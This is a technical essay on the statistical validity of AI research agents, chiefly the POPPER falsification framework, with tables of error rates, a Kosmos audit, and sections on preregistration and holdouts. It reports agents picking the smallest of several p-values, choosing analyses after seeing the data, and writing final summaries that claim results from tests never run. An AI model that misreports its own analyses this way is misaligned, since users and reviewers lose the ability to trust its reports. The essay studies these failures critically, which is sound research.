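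The optional stopping assumption is that the decision to stop depends only on the data used so far. It is the easiest assumption to satisfy, because the software stops when the product reaches 1/α or the tests run out. A user who resets the product to 1 and restarts an unsuccessful run loses the guarantee.

The proof combines the three conditions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the implication condition makes every null sub-hypothesis true, and the sequential information condition keeps the average of each new factor at or below 1. The running product is therefore an e-process, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tests can concern different sub-hypotheses, and the agent can choose each one after seeing the result of the last.

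### How well the agents meet the assumptions

The main protection for sequential information is that the design agent sees only metadata, such as table and column names. The published prompt also includes example rows, but a row or so from a table with thousands probably reveals little. Jin adds that the condition holds if the agents do not reuse data across rounds.

All four tests in the GRAP2 run used the same table of gene expression across tissues, and three of them examined essentially the same correlation: on its own, after adjusting for a gene that is active everywhere, and in comparison with randomly chosen genes. The e-values were 2.84, 1.17, 2.99 and 2.11. POPPER multiplied them to get 20.9, but multiplying e-values from the same data is not valid, and their average is only 2.3. According to the benchmark, GRAP2 does regulate IL-2, so POPPER reached the right verdict, but with much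 weaker evidence than a value of 20.9 implies.

Also, only the design agent is restricted to metadata. The execution agent opens the data before choosing an analysis, which brings back the forking paths that Gelman and Loken described. In the last LCP2 test, the agent tested whether the gene was more active in immune tissues than elsewhere. It printed the expression levels in 54 tissues, sorted from highest to lowest, and then decided that the tissues ranked first, second and fourth counted as immune. The resulting p-value of 0.00008 multiplied the product by 56 and decided the outcome. Blood, spleen and lymphocytes are sensible choices, and the agent might have made them without seeing the ranking, but we can't tell from one run.

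The assumption of sequential information also requires the agents' training to be independent of the data. This is hard to guarantee for public datasets, because a language model may have been trained on papers that analysed the same tables and may have learned which relationships were significant. Unpublished data would be a better choice for anyone who wants the theorem to apply.

### Error rates and power

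Huang and colleagues evaluated POPPER on two collections of hypotheses. DiscoveryBench supplied 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and engineering. One is that from 1700 BCE onwards people used more hatchets and swords and fewer daggers. The other collection, TargetVal, concerns whether particular genes regulate IL-2 or interferon-gamma, both immune signalling proteins. The agents could use 22 tables with about 85 million records. The researchers took the correct answers from laboratory experiments that altered gene activity in human T cells.

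The POPPER paper created false hypotheses by shuffling dataset columns so that the claimed relationships disappeared. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 and could use up to three tests on DiscoveryBench and up to five on TargetVal, with α = 0.1. Each figure in the table is an average over five runs.

| Method | Type I error, DiscoveryBench | Type I error, IL-2 | Type I error, interferon-gamma | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, IL-2 | Power, interferon-gamma |
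|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Self-Refine | 11.7% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 47.6% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| POPPER with Fisher's test | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| POPPER with estimated likelihoods | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% | 42.8% | 18.5% | 35.7% |
| POPPER without relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

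ReAct is a general method in which an agent alternates between reasoning and running code. Self-Refine writes code and revises it after criticism. Neither has a special procedure for controlling errors. ReAct accepted none of the false gene hypotheses, but this means little because it also accepted almost none of the true ones. The version with estimated likelihoods uses a language model to estimate how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and this version's error rate ranged from 1.6% to 18.0%.

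Dividing power by the false-positive rate gives the likelihood ratio that Kamitani and Shirakawa use. By this measure, POPPER is the best of these methods at telling true hypotheses from false ones, with a ratio between 6 and 7 on all three sets. Fisher's test has more power, but its ratio is only 2.4 to 3.8. ReAct's ratio is 4.9 on DiscoveryBench. Self-Refine's is 4.1 on DiscoveryBench and 1.0 on interferon-gamma, where its acceptance of a hypothesis is no evidence that the hypothesis is true.

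Huang and colleagues write that POPPER stayed below the nominal error rate of 10% on all the datasets, although its 10.3% result is slightly above it. They count a method as controlling the error if 10% lies within one standard deviation of its measured error rate. Self-Refine also meets this criterion on DiscoveryBench, at 11.7% with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but they mark it as a failure. Counting it as a pass would not change the ranking, because POPPER has more power.

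### Why an error rate near 10% is too high

An error rate close to α is evidence that the theorem's assumptions failed, because the theorem gives an upper limit and the true rate with this calibrator should be far below it. If the main null hypothesis is true and the p-values are valid, the first test takes the product to 10 only if p ≤ 0.0025, which has a probability of 0.25%. The second test adds 0.37 percentage points and the third adds 0.41, so the total is 1.0% after three tests. After five, it is 1.8%.

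If κ was 0.5 throughout, as in the published logs, the measured rates are about ten times higher on DiscoveryBench and nearly five times higher on the gene sets, so some of the p-values or sub-hypotheses must have been invalid. Repeating the same test on the same data cannot explain all of the increase, because three identical p-values would produce a false positive only 5.4% of the time. POPPER's error rate stayed near 10% because the calibrator leaves a large margin, and the errors used up nearly all of it. Huang and colleagues also report that the error rate stayed under control at other values of α and that power rose with the number of tests. These measurements are useful, but they cover one system, and a user with a different model or different data can't assume that the margin will be large enough.

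Fisher's combined test has no such margin. It adds the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that the tests are independent and their number is fixed. If the software checks the combined result after each of three valid tests, as it does with e-values, the error rate is already 18%. The measured error rate of 31.1% on DiscoveryBench is further evidence of faulty p-values.

Shuffled data may also make the task too easy. In real data, a gene that does not regulate IL-2 can still correlate with it because both are active in immune tissue. Shuffling removes that correlation too, so the error rate for false hypotheses about genes could be much higher than 8% on real data. Shuffling also removes anything in the datasets that a language model might remember.

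### What the relevance check contributes

Without the relevance checker, POPPER's agent can test anything loosely connected with a gene, and it will often find something significant. Removing the checker raised the error rate from 8.2% to 34.0% on the IL-2 hypotheses and from 8.5% to 30.0% on interferon-gamma. Power rose too, but the likelihood ratio for IL-2 fell from 7.1 to 2.6.

Jin explains that the team shuffled only the relevant columns, which probably left real relationships elsewhere in the databases, so irrelevant tests could still succeed. The effect on DiscoveryBench was much smaller, an increase from 10.3% to 13.4%, perhaps because each hypothesis there comes with its own few datasets and the agent has less unrelated data to test.

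On DiscoveryBench, replacing the e-values with Fisher's test weakened error control far more than removing the relevance check did, but on the gene hypotheses the relevance check mattered more. The theorem assumes implication, so for questions like the gene hypotheses, POPPER's error control depends at least as much on a language model's judgement as on the statistics.

### Using POPPER on many hypotheses

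POPPER limits the false-positive rate for only one hypothesis at a time. Colquhoun's example has 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true. With the error rate and power it had on DiscoveryBench, POPPER would validate about 64 of the true hypotheses and 93 of the false ones, so 59% of its findings would be false. For this reason, Huang and colleagues warn against treating validated hypotheses as true discoveries. They suggest applying a Bonferroni correction or e-BH across the hypotheses, but they did not test either.

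Using e-BH would require a change to the stopping rule. At α = 0.1, its threshold is 10 if it accepts every hypothesis on the list and higher otherwise. A run that stops as soon as the product passes 10 will therefore often end with too little evidence, so the user would have to let promising runs continue.

### The comparison with human experts

Huang and colleagues also gave the IL-2 task to nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians. Each tested two hypotheses at α = 0.1, using the same databases as POPPER. The hypothesis was true in half of the 18 tasks and false in the other half. The participants could use the internet and language models for help with code and statistics, but not to look up the answer. Six rated themselves as experts in analysing genetic data, one as intermediate and two as beginners.

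POPPER finished 9.7 times faster than the participants, wrote 3.6 times as much code and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Both detected six of the nine true hypotheses. Apparently, POPPER accepted one of the nine false hypotheses and the participants accepted two. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference in error rate or power, and note that the sample was small.

The comparison with experts was too small to support the claim that POPPER matches them. The 95% confidence interval for six successes in nine runs is 30% to 93%, and the interval for one error in nine runs is 0.3% to 48%. If POPPER had detected all nine true hypotheses, the difference from six would not have been significant by Fisher's exact test (p = 0.21), nor would it have been if POPPER had detected only two. Reliably distinguishing an error rate of 11% from one of 22% would take about 175 false hypotheses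 in each group.

The difference in speed is more convincing because it is so large. It would matter most to a laboratory with hundreds of candidate genes and few people to check them, provided that reviewing POPPER's analyses does not use up the time saved.

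## Where falsification-based validation fails

POPPER's error rates suggest that the theorem's assumptions do not always hold, and Huang and colleagues published enough logs and error counts to trace how those assumptions fail. Some failures come from weak language models and should become rarer as models improve, but others would remain even if the agents made no coding or statistical mistakes.

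### When an irrelevant test counts as support

The implication assumption requires every null sub-hypothesis to be true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. Suppose POPPER checks whether a gene regulates IL-2 by comparing the gene's activity in immune tissue with its activity elsewhere. A gene with no influence on IL-2 can be far more active in immune tissue because it does some other job there. The null sub-hypothesis of "no difference between tissues" is then false, and the test correctly rejects it. POPPER then counts the tiny p-value as evidence that the gene regulates IL-2, and more data would only make the p-value smaller.

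Two of the published runs considered this test and reached opposite decisions. For the gene LCP2, the design agent approved it, reasoning that a gene that doesn't regulate IL-2 has no need to be active in the cells that make IL-2. That is true, but the test assumes that such a gene is not more active in those cells. For RAB39A, the design agent rejected the test because a gene could be highly active in immune tissue for reasons other than regulating IL-2.

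The relevance checker is supposed to catch such mistakes, but its prompt has it score the strength of the evidence, the connection to a mechanism and the predictive value of a test. It does not check whether the null sub-hypothesis would hold if the main null hypothesis did. The checker gave the LCP2 test a passing score of 0.8, even though its own explanation included the flaw that LCP2 could be active in these cells without regulating IL-2.

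Three of the paper's authors also rated a sample of 90 proposed tests. The checker rated 85% of the tests "strongly implied", while the human raters gave 77% that rating. Their scores had a correlation of 0.55, so the checker and the humans often disagreed about individual tests. Based on the percentages alone, they could have disagreed on anywhere from 8% to 38% of the tests.

Even at the lower end, the humans would have rejected 8 of every 85 tests that the checker passed. If these rejections are independent, a run of five approved tests has a 39% chance of including at least one test the humans would have rejected. Not all such tests will break the implication assumption, but the humans used the checker's own rubric, so a test they accepted could still break it.

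### When the p-value is wrong

According to the benchmark, RAB39A does not regulate IL-2, but POPPER validated the hypothesis that it does, with a running product of about one million. After rejecting the tissue test, the design agent proposed checking whether genetic variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead looked up variants that affect the activity of RAB39A in neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. It found four, converted their scores to p-values and reported the smallest, 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. The relevance checker couldn't have prevented this because it is given only the proposal, not the code.

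Reporting the smallest of four p-values was also a mistake, but it had little effect here. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would have halved the e-value, leaving a product of about 500,000. The test addressed the wrong question, which no adjustment to its p-value could have fixed. If the assumptions held, a false hypothesis would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a product of one million, so a huge e-value for an uncertain hypothesis is a good reason to read the code.

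In the LCP2 run, the execution agent was much more careful. It found a p-value of 0.000067 for a link between LCP2 variants and the percentage of lymphocytes in the blood, then multiplied it by 1,414, the number of traits in the table, to get 0.094. Without that correction, the product of e-values would have reached 15.3 and POPPER would have validated the hypothesis one test earlier. The prompt includes an instruction to combine multiple p-values rigorously, but the agent doesn't follow it in every run.

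The agent made a less obvious error in its third test of GRAP2, where it calculated the p-value as the share of 500 shuffles that gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one. If no shuffle had done so, p would have been 0 and the e-value infinite, which would have validated the hypothesis immediately. The standard fix, which the agent had used in its first test, is to add one to both the numerator and the denominator of that share.

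Shuffling also treats the 54 tissues in the table as interchangeable, although 13 of them are parts of the nervous system with similar gene activity. The table therefore contains less information than 54 independent tissues would, so the p-values may be too small.

Huang and colleagues collected 128 logs of failed runs to find out which mistakes were most common. They read 20 logs to draw up a list of failure types, used OpenAI's o1 to label all 128, and agreed with 93% of the labels in a sample of 30.

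| Type of failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Misread p-value | 35.9% |
| Test too weak to settle the question | 28.1% |
| Test that breaks the implication assumption | 17.2% |
| Faulty implementation | 8.6% |
| Relevant data not found | 7.0% |
| Hallucination | 0.8% |

POPPER's failures include accepting false hypotheses and missing true ones. Weak tests and missing data mostly reduce power, which is tolerable in a system meant to limit false positives. Tests that break the implication assumption are more dangerous because they tend to validate false hypotheses. Misread p-values, the largest group of failures, can either reduce power or validate false hypotheses. This group includes ignoring a test's assumptions and failing to notice an invalid p-value.

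Huang and colleagues saw no signs of p-hacking in the 128 logs, but this is only mildly reassuring because of how they classified the RAB39A run. In that run, the agent chose the smallest of four p-values. This arguably fits their definition of p-hacking, which includes selective reporting, but they classified the run as a faulty implementation and a misread p-value.

A user who reads only POPPER's final summary may miss all of this. The summary for LCP2 reported a strong correlation with IL-2 and significant physical interactions with proteins that regulate it. But the agent never ran the correlation test, the interaction test found nothing, and both had p-values of 1.

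### How much depends on the language model

The theorem does not specify which language model runs the agents, but in practice the choice matters a great deal. Huang and colleagues ran POPPER with five models from 2024 at a nominal error rate of 10%.

| Model | Type I error, DiscoveryBench | Type I error, IL-2 | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, IL-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 23.0% | 78.0% | 84.4% | 83.5% |
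| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7% | 11.6% | 69.0% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4o | 14.3% | 9.6% | 73.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10.3% | 8.2% | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| o1 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 65.4% | 33.6% |

With Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses about IL-2 and 83.5% of the true ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished true hypotheses from false ones. With o1, it accepted a true hypothesis nearly 11 times as often as a false one. Huang and colleagues describe the error control of the four stronger models as reasonable, but Llama and GPT-4o fail the paper's own criterion on DiscoveryBench because their error rates are more than one standard deviation above 10%.

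Newer models write better code, but they still make mistakes when choosing a statistical test. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) introduced P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics, biology and medicine. Each task gives an agent a scientific question and a dataset but doesn't name a statistical method. The agent has to return a p-value and decide whether to reject the null hypothesis, and the software compares both with an expert-checked reference analysis. Some datasets contain common traps, such as outliers or clustered observations.

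In one task, GPT-5.4 had to test whether a tumour's number of mutations is related to its purity. It noticed a few extreme outliers, ran a linear regression anyway and reported a highly significant association that depended on them. A rank-based test, which outliers barely affect, found no significant association. POPPER would have turned the regression's p-value into strong evidence. Huang and colleagues found that POPPER's agents used rank-based and other non-parametric tests most often, which gives some protection against this mistake.

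Miao and colleagues also trained a 14-billion-parameter model to carry out hypothesis tests. On the hardest tasks, its success rate was up to 26% higher, in relative terms, than that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much stronger general model. DeepSeek must therefore have failed at least a fifth of those tasks, since a success rate cannot exceed 100%. They collected worked training examples from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which followed a fixed procedure that included checking each test's assumptions. About 16% of Claude's attempts failed a quality filter, some perhaps only because of formatting.

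These numbers suggest that users shouldn't assume an agent's p-values are valid just because it runs on a 2026 model. They don't directly measure the false-positive rate, because some wrong p-values are too large and an agent can lose marks for a defensible method that differs from the reference analysis.

### Knowing the data and choosing the best result

The sequential information assumption fails when the agents reuse data, as in the GRAP2 run, or when the design agent learned in training which genes correlate with IL-2 in a public dataset. The design agent can then use those correlations to pick a test that is likely to succeed, even though it sees only column names.

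*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) offers some evidence that agents can favor familiar knowledge over the data. Agents had to work out slightly altered laws of physics from observations of simulated worlds. In one world, drag rose with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of 1. One agent's own fit gave about 1.54, but the agent reported the familiar linear law because that was simpler. The study is small and unfinished, with 22 of 60 planned trials graded, and it cannot show that training caused such choices. If training does have this effect, POPPER could miss surprising truths as well as accept familiar errors.

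An execution agent can do even more damage than a design agent, because it sees the data. Suppose that in each round it tries ten independent analyses of a true null hypothesis and reports only the smallest p-value. The chance that all ten p-values exceed p is (1 − p)^10, so the smallest has density 10(1 − p)^9. With the calibrator 0.5/√p, the expected e-value is

∫ 0.5p^(−1/2) × 10(1 − p)^9 dp ≈ 2.84,

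where p runs from 0 to 1. That is nearly three times the limit for a valid e-value, and for n analyses it grows roughly as 0.89√n.

The excess compounds because POPPER multiplies the e-values. After five rounds, the expected product is 184 instead of 1. The chance of validating a false hypothesis at α = 0.1 is about 46% within three rounds and 88% within five, compared with 1.0% and 1.8% if the agent runs one analysis per round. The log would contain five correctly calibrated e-values, and a reader who saw only the reported p-values would have no reason to doubt them.

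Choosing between even two analyses raises the expected e-value to 1.33 and the chance of a false validation within three rounds to 3.5%, which is still below 10%. But the running product of e-values then tends to grow even when there is no effect, so with unlimited rounds POPPER would eventually validate every false hypothesis.

Analyses of the same dataset are usually correlated, which makes the inflation smaller. If the agent chose the ten analyses before looking at the data and records all ten p-values, multiplying the smallest by ten before calibrating it restores the guarantee.

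### False hypotheses that look true in real data

The shuffling that created POPPER's false hypotheses also removed confounding, in which a common cause produces a misleading association, such as between two genes active in the same immune tissue. The GRAP2 run gives an idea of how common such associations are in real data. In the last test, the agent compared GRAP2's correlation with IL-2 to those of 500 random genes, and 28 of them (5.6%) had a correlation at least as high. At that rate, about 1,000 of the table's 18,639 genes would match or exceed GRAP2's correlation with IL-2, and presumably most of them don't regulate it.

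The decisive LCP2 test would have been even easier for a false hypothesis to pass. Its p-value depends only on how the three immune tissues rank among all 54. Of the 24,804 ways to choose three tissues from 54, only two rank at least as high as LCP2's first, second and fourth places, so p = 2/24,804. Any gene with the same ranking multiplies the product by 56, whatever it does in those cells, which is enough to validate a hypothesis even after two tests with p = 1.

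A harder test than shuffling could use genes that are active in immune tissue but had no detectable effect on IL-2 in the laboratory screens behind the benchmark's correct answers. The screens will have missed some real effects, but running POPPER on these genes would still be more informative about its error rate than running it on shuffled columns.

A wrong explanation can fit the data well, so a better statistical test doesn't necessarily rule it out. In Chauhan's experiment, ten of the laws that agents proposed passed a test on new data, but six of the ten had the wrong mechanism. One agent described a pendulum with a linear law that was wrong but predicted its motion almost perfectly.

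An experiment can distinguish causation from correlation in cases where observational data cannot. If a researcher silences a gene in randomly chosen cells and IL-2 production falls, a shared association with white blood cells no longer explains the result. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that claims agents make from existing data should face attempts at falsification before anyone accepts them. It credits POPPER with showing that agents can do this, but notes that the system works only with static databases. Huang and colleagues say POPPER, their framework, could also run laboratory experiments, but they have not tested this.

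Few research agents of any kind have such an outside check. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran a closed loop from results to the next experiment. Seven only reran their procedure, and one claimed a validated loop without external confirmation. Only the ninth had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

### An audit of Kosmos

Researchers can also try to falsify an agent's claims after the fact, as *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) did with the research system Kosmos in radiation biology. The paper reconstructed Kosmos's analyses and compared each proposed gene or gene set with thousands chosen at random from the same data. This test is harder to pass than shuffling, because random genes share many of the background correlations.

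| Claim by Kosmos | Data | Result | Random alternatives that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of DNA damage response genes predicts the response of p53, a protein that reacts to DNA damage | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | False |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how strongly radiation suppresses a group of genes | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
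| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Well supported |
| A 12-gene signature predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613 | 1.66% | Plausible but uncertain |

The first verdict is too strong. Four cell lines have only 24 possible rankings, so even a perfect correlation would have an ordinary two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083. The data could neither establish nor refute the claim, and Kosmos shouldn't have presented it as a finding.

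The verdict on CDO1 is too generous for a different reason. Kosmos had already analysed the dataset used to test the gene. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 had a correlation at least as strong as CDO1's, which would be impressive if Kosmos had named CDO1 before seeing the data. But a search through thousands of genes will easily find one in the top 0.4%. The comparison shows that CDO1 stands out from a typical gene, but not that it stands out from the best gene a search would find by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they reused Kosmos's data and that independent data would have been better. CDO1 is worth testing on a new set of cell lines.

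The prostate signature shows why the choice of null hypothesis matters. An ordinary test of the signature gave p = 0.007, which clearly rejects the null hypothesis of no association. But 37% of random signatures had a hazard ratio at least as far from 1, so Nusrat and Nusrat called the result uncertain. They suspect that many gene sets predict recurrence because those sets reflect how fast the tumour's cells divide.

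However, the hazard ratio is a poor way to compare signatures. It measures the change in risk per unit of average gene activity, so a signature that varies little between patients can have a large ratio without separating patients well. Concordance doesn't depend on the units, and only 1.66% of random signatures matched the 12 genes on that measure. But as with CDO1, Kosmos may have found the signature by searching the same patients' data.

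An audit like this can show that a claim is no better than chance, as it did for OGT, but it can't confirm a claim using the same data that suggested it. This audit also covered only three hypotheses from one field, so it is weak evidence of how often Kosmos is right.

### A thousand hypotheses at once

Suppose a laboratory uses POPPER to screen 1,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, and all of its assumptions hold. With a Type I error rate of 10% and power of 0.6, POPPER validates 99 of the 990 false hypotheses and 6 of the 10 true ones, so 94% of the validated hypotheses are false. With valid p-values and five tests per hypothesis, the actual error rate would be about 1.8%, but POPPER would still validate about 18 false hypotheses along with the 6 true ones.

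The natural fix is to apply e-BH to the final e-values. For an FDR of 10% among 1,000 hypotheses, a hypothesis validated alone needs a product of 10,000, while six validated together need about 1,667 each. A true hypothesis could reach 1,667 with five tests, each at p = 0.013, provided the laboratory doesn't stop the run when the product reaches 10.

This repair limits chance findings but does nothing about invalid tests. Huang and colleagues published final e-value products for four genes. The three true hypotheses, for GRAP2, LCP2 and ZAP70, had products between 20 and 31, partly because those runs stopped soon after passing 10. The false positive, RAB39A, had a product of about one million. If those four were part of the laboratory's screen and no other hypothesis had strong evidence, e-BH would discard the three true hypotheses and accept the false one. A laboratory should therefore check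 the code behind its largest e-values first.

### Is this falsification?

Popper wanted scientists to derive a risky prediction from a theory and try to prove the theory wrong. POPPER is instead designed to reject the null hypothesis of no effect, so a theory may pass even if it predicts very little. For GRAP2, either a positive or a negative correlation with IL-2 would have counted as support, and the design agent didn't predict how large the correlation would be.

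Failed predictions also count very little against the theory. A test can at most halve the evidence for it, when p = 1, so one strong result can outweigh several failures. The design agent wrote that GRAP2's hypothesis would be in doubt if tissues without GRAP2 didn't also tend to lack IL-2. The test of this pattern gave a non-significant p = 0.18, yet the software multiplied the evidence for the hypothesis by 1.17. In its final summary, the language model wrote that the tests had failed to falsify the hypothesis, when they had actually rejected the null hypothesis.

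Falsification also faces the Duhem–Quine problem, which is that no experiment tests a hypothesis alone. Every prediction also relies on assumptions about instruments, data and background theory, so if the prediction fails, a scientist can blame one of those assumptions and keep the hypothesis. For LCP2, the agent found no interactions with proteins in the IL-2 pathway, but only three of the nearly 400,000 interactions in the database involved LCP2, so it would be reasonable to blame the database. Successful tests have the same problem, because a significant result may come from confounding or a bug.

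Huang and colleagues acknowledge this debate and cite the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who judged hypotheses as parts of larger, changing systems of theory. They treat assumptions such as the relevance of a dataset as conditions to meet before testing. In POPPER, a language model decides whether those conditions hold, so all the problems with the relevance checker apply here too.

The best defense of POPPER is that a test is risky if a false hypothesis would probably fail it. By that standard, a test that a false hypothesis has at most a 10% chance of passing is risky, even if its formal target is "no effect". I find this convincing when the assumptions hold. When they don't, a gene that is merely active in white blood cells can pass easily, and passing is no evidence that it regulates IL-2. The philosophical objection is therefore strongest when the statistical guarantee has already failed.

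An agent can also test a hypothesis more directly. CriticAL, a 2024 system that Huang and colleagues cite, uses language models to look for discrepancies between a statistical model's predictions and the data. A significant result counts against the statistical model. POPPER could do something similar. Its design agent would state the smallest effect that its hypothesis predicts, such as a correlation of at least 0.3, and POPPER would run a second e-process against that prediction. A run could then refute the user's hypothesis, validate it or end without enough evidence for either.

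## Fixing hypotheses and data before the search

POPPER and DISCO both need data that played no part in choosing the test. An agent that has opened the whole file no longer has such data. Researchers can secure it in advance by preregistering, which means recording the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data that will test them. They can also set aside a holdout, which is data kept from the search and used only to test what the search found.

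Psychologists took up preregistration after a large project repeated published studies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts that 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with preregistration limiting p-hacking, although researchers who preregister may also choose different questions.

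### What a plan for an agent must contain

The table shows a plan for an agent that will analyse a trial like the simulated employment programme.

| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The programme raises employment |
| Outcome | Whether the participant has a job after 12 months |
| Exclusions | Only participants with no 12-month record |
| Statistical model | Regression on treatment, controlling for site, two-sided, α = 0.05 |
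| Stopping rule | One analysis, after all 2,000 participants reach 12 months |
| Family | This one test; every other result counts as exploratory |
| Prompt | The full text, word for word |
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and its tools |
| Number of runs | One; a second only if the code crashes; report both |

A plan for a human analyst would stop at the row for the family of tests. The other three rows matter because a user can reword the prompt, switch models or run the agent again until the answer improves. Vaccaro wrote a template for experiments in which agents are the subjects, but most of its fields also suit agents that analyse data. The fields cover verbatim prompts, exact model versions and a history of pilot tests, including how many prompts the researcher tried. In a simulation testing whether language models anchor on a number they have just seen, Vaccaro compared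 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

An agent given a fixed prompt can still vary the analysis. Every agent in the null trials by Gunsilius and colleagues got the same request but could choose the outcome, sample and controls. It is safer to have the agent write the whole analysis script before it sees the data, try the script on simulated data and then lock it.

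Software can enforce the lock with hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents that change if anyone edits the file. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on a year of experiments they cannot undo, could start its formal run only if the hashes of 167 files and six prompts matched the locked versions. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes the team recorded afterwards from a copy uploaded before the run.

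### How a plan fails

If an agent writes the plan after reading the data, the plan can look exactly like an honest one, but the p-value will be as misleading as if there were no plan. The usual remedy is to submit the plan to a registry that dates it, but the date doesn't show what the agent had already read. A log of the files the agent opened helps, and having the data owner withhold the data until they receive the plan helps more. Neither safeguard works for a public dataset that the user could already have analysed on another computer.

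A user may also register many plans and report only one. An agent can write twenty plans in minutes, each with a different outcome. Even if the programme has no effect, at least one plan will probably produce a significant result by chance, and that plan will have a genuine time stamp. A public count of plans lets readers treat all twenty as one family of tests and require p ≤ 0.0025. The count misses plans registered under another name and searches done before any plan was registered. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie about their pilots, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier.

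Finally, the agent may already know the answer from its training, as POPPER's agents might with public datasets. Time-stamping the plan doesn't solve this, because other researchers had searched the data before anyone wrote the plan. The hypothesis has to be tested on data collected after both the model's training and the plan. This takes time and money, and the new data can still have the same confounding as the old.

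*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) applies the same idea to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts. In such a study, the researcher can reword the labelling prompt until the labels give the desired result, and only then register it. Under the paper's protocol, the researcher registers the full procedure and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the procedure on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

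Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. Across 20 models and 11 ways of setting up the task, 23 combinations produced a false effect in the reviews, and 17 of those (74%) disappeared with the next model. For the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) disappeared. In their own preregistered experiment, six of seven false effects disappeared. A researcher choosing a random date would have waited 14.5 days on average for the next model.

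About a quarter of the false effects survived, far more than 5%, partly because the definition of a false effect was loose. In the diary task, it was enough for 53% of answers to favour the second day, whereas a significance test would have required 59%. By the looser definition, 44 of the 184 usable results (24%) were false effects, so a setup that had already produced one was hardly more likely than any other to produce one on the next model (27%). For the diaries, searching on the old model therefore gave almost no advantage on the new one. Preventing such an advantage is the purpose of the protocol, but the researcher still needs a proper significance test at the end.

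### Searching one part of the data and testing on the other

If no new data will be collected, a user can split the existing data at random and keep one part as a holdout. The agent searches the other part without restriction and submits one claim with one fixed analysis, which the software then runs on the holdout. Because the holdout did not influence the choice of claim or analysis, the p-value is valid even after thousands of searches.

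The final test has less power because it uses fewer observations. The table shows results for an effect that a fixed test on all the data would detect 80% of the time.

| Share of data in the holdout | Power, two-sided test | Power, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 76% |
| 50% | 51% | 63% |
| 30% | 34% | 46% |
| 20% | 24% | 35% |

The one-sided column is valid if the agent states the direction of the effect before the software opens the holdout. The figures also assume that the agent picks the right hypothesis, which gets harder as the share of data used for the search shrinks. If the agent submits ten claims, a Bonferroni correction for all ten lowers the one-sided power for each to 28% when half the data is held out.

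The split must keep related records together. If one patient contributes several records, all of them must go into the same part, or the agent will have already seen data from patients in the test set. A holdout also has the same systematic errors as the rest of the dataset, so a correlation caused by confounding will appear in both parts.

### Why a reused holdout wears out

Researchers rarely use a holdout just once. If a claim fails, they send the agent back to improve it and test again on the same data. The agent learns something about the holdout from each result and can use that to build its next claim.

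Suppose a holdout contains 1,000 patients whose outcomes are coin flips. An agent submits 1,000 random rules for predicting the outcome and learns how accurate each one is. It reverses every rule that scored below 50%, then combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The vote will be right for about 79% of the holdout patients but only 50% of new ones. The holdout result would easily survive a Bonferroni correction for 1,001 tests, because it is 18 standard errors above chance. The best of 1,000 rules fixed in advance would typically score only about 55%.

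Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, asked whether a better method of answering questions could prevent this. In their setup, a program uses n records to answer questions about the population, such as what fraction of people have a given trait. If all the questions are fixed in advance, the program can answer exponentially many accurately by reporting the sample averages, but if each question can depend on earlier answers, no efficient program can stay accurate for more than roughly n³ questions.

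In the proof, an analyst identifies the records the program holds, one at a time. The analyst asks about n² carefully designed questions to reveal one record, leaves that record out of later questions, and repeats. After about n rounds, the analyst knows nearly the whole sample and can ask questions that the program will get badly wrong. The result assumes standard cryptography and data with enough variables relative to the number of records. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (2014) later lowered the limit to about n² questions in total.

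With n = 2,000 participants, n² is four million questions, and the analyst in the proof is an adversary who knows the true population, so the limit will not affect an ordinary agent. The coin-flip example is more relevant in practice, because an agent that receives exact scores can mislead itself within about n questions.

### The reusable holdout

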